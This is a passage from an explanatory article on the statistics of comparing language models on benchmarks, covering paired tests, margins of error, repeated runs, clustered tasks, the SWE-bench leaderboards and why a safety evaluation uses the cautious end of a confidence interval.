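| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 58 | 12 |
| A fails | 2 | 28 |

The models have the same result on 86 tasks, so only the other 14 help to compare them, and A wins 12 of those. The standard error of the difference is

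√((0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²) / 100) = 0.036

where 0.10 is the difference between the two scores. The margin of error is therefore about 7 points, and A's 10-point lead is unlikely to be chance. If each model had attempted a different set of 100 tasks, the margin would be 13 points, and the same lead would prove little. Matching the precision of the shared test would take about 350 tasks per model.

The saving depends on how often the models agree. If A's successes were unrelated to B's, testing both on the same tasks would save nothing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that using the same questions typically halves the variance, so about half as many tasks are enough. The saving in the example above is larger.

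Repeating each task also helps, because a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Wang found that when two models answered the same questions, this variation between runs was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was 11 points with separate questions, 8 with shared questions, and between 2 and 4 when Wang also averaged repeated answers.

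As with Real-SWE's ten tasks, though, repeated runs can't make up for having too few tasks. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of solving a task varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks. A score on ten such tasks would have a margin of error of about 18 points even after unlimited runs.

Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Ten changes to the same billing module may all depend on one quirk, so a model that handles the quirk wrongly could fail all ten. Miller recommends treating such tasks as a cluster when calculating the standard error. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. None of these calculations corrects for faulty tests or an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

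### What public scores are still good for

A private test takes work, and a benchmark with inaccurate scores can still rank models correctly. If bad tests lower every model's score by about 15 points, the ranking stays the same. A fixed benchmark can also show progress. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% in 2024 to 81% in early 2026, far more than familiarity with the projects seems to add. Better models and better scaffolds probably explain most of the rise.

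The objection is sound when the models' scores are far apart. On the full SWE-bench, where the 24 entries scored between 0.2% and 52.6%, Liu and colleagues could statistically separate 14 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring entries. On Verified, they couldn't separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. The top ten entries on Verified all solved the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks could distinguish them.

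Grading errors matter most when comparing models with similar scores, because they rarely affect every model equally. A team can reasonably use public scores to rule out models that are far behind on relevant benchmarks. To choose among the remaining few, the team needs its own test. If that test also shows no clear difference between them, the team can decide based on price and speed.

### When the decision is about safety

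A buyer wants to know how well a model will usually do their company's work. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs to know the most it could do for a skilled user. OpenAI uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The company warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

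Underestimating a model's ability may lead a buyer to miss a useful tool, or lead a developer to release, without adequate safeguards, a model that can attack computer systems. Tests can hide ability by rejecting correct answers, leaving out context or using poor scaffolds. For example, missing project code hid GPT-4's ability when it wrote classes for RepoClassBench. A safety test should therefore give the model good tools, enough time and repeated attempts, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

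For a dangerous ability, the cautious figure is the upper end of the margin of error. A model that fails all 20 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 3% at the same confidence level takes about 100 failures in a row on independent tasks.

Overestimating a model's skill is more dangerous than underestimating it when people rely on the model as a safeguard. For example, if a team uses a model to look for security flaws before releasing software, any flaws it misses may reach users. In that case, the lower end of the range is the cautious figure to use.
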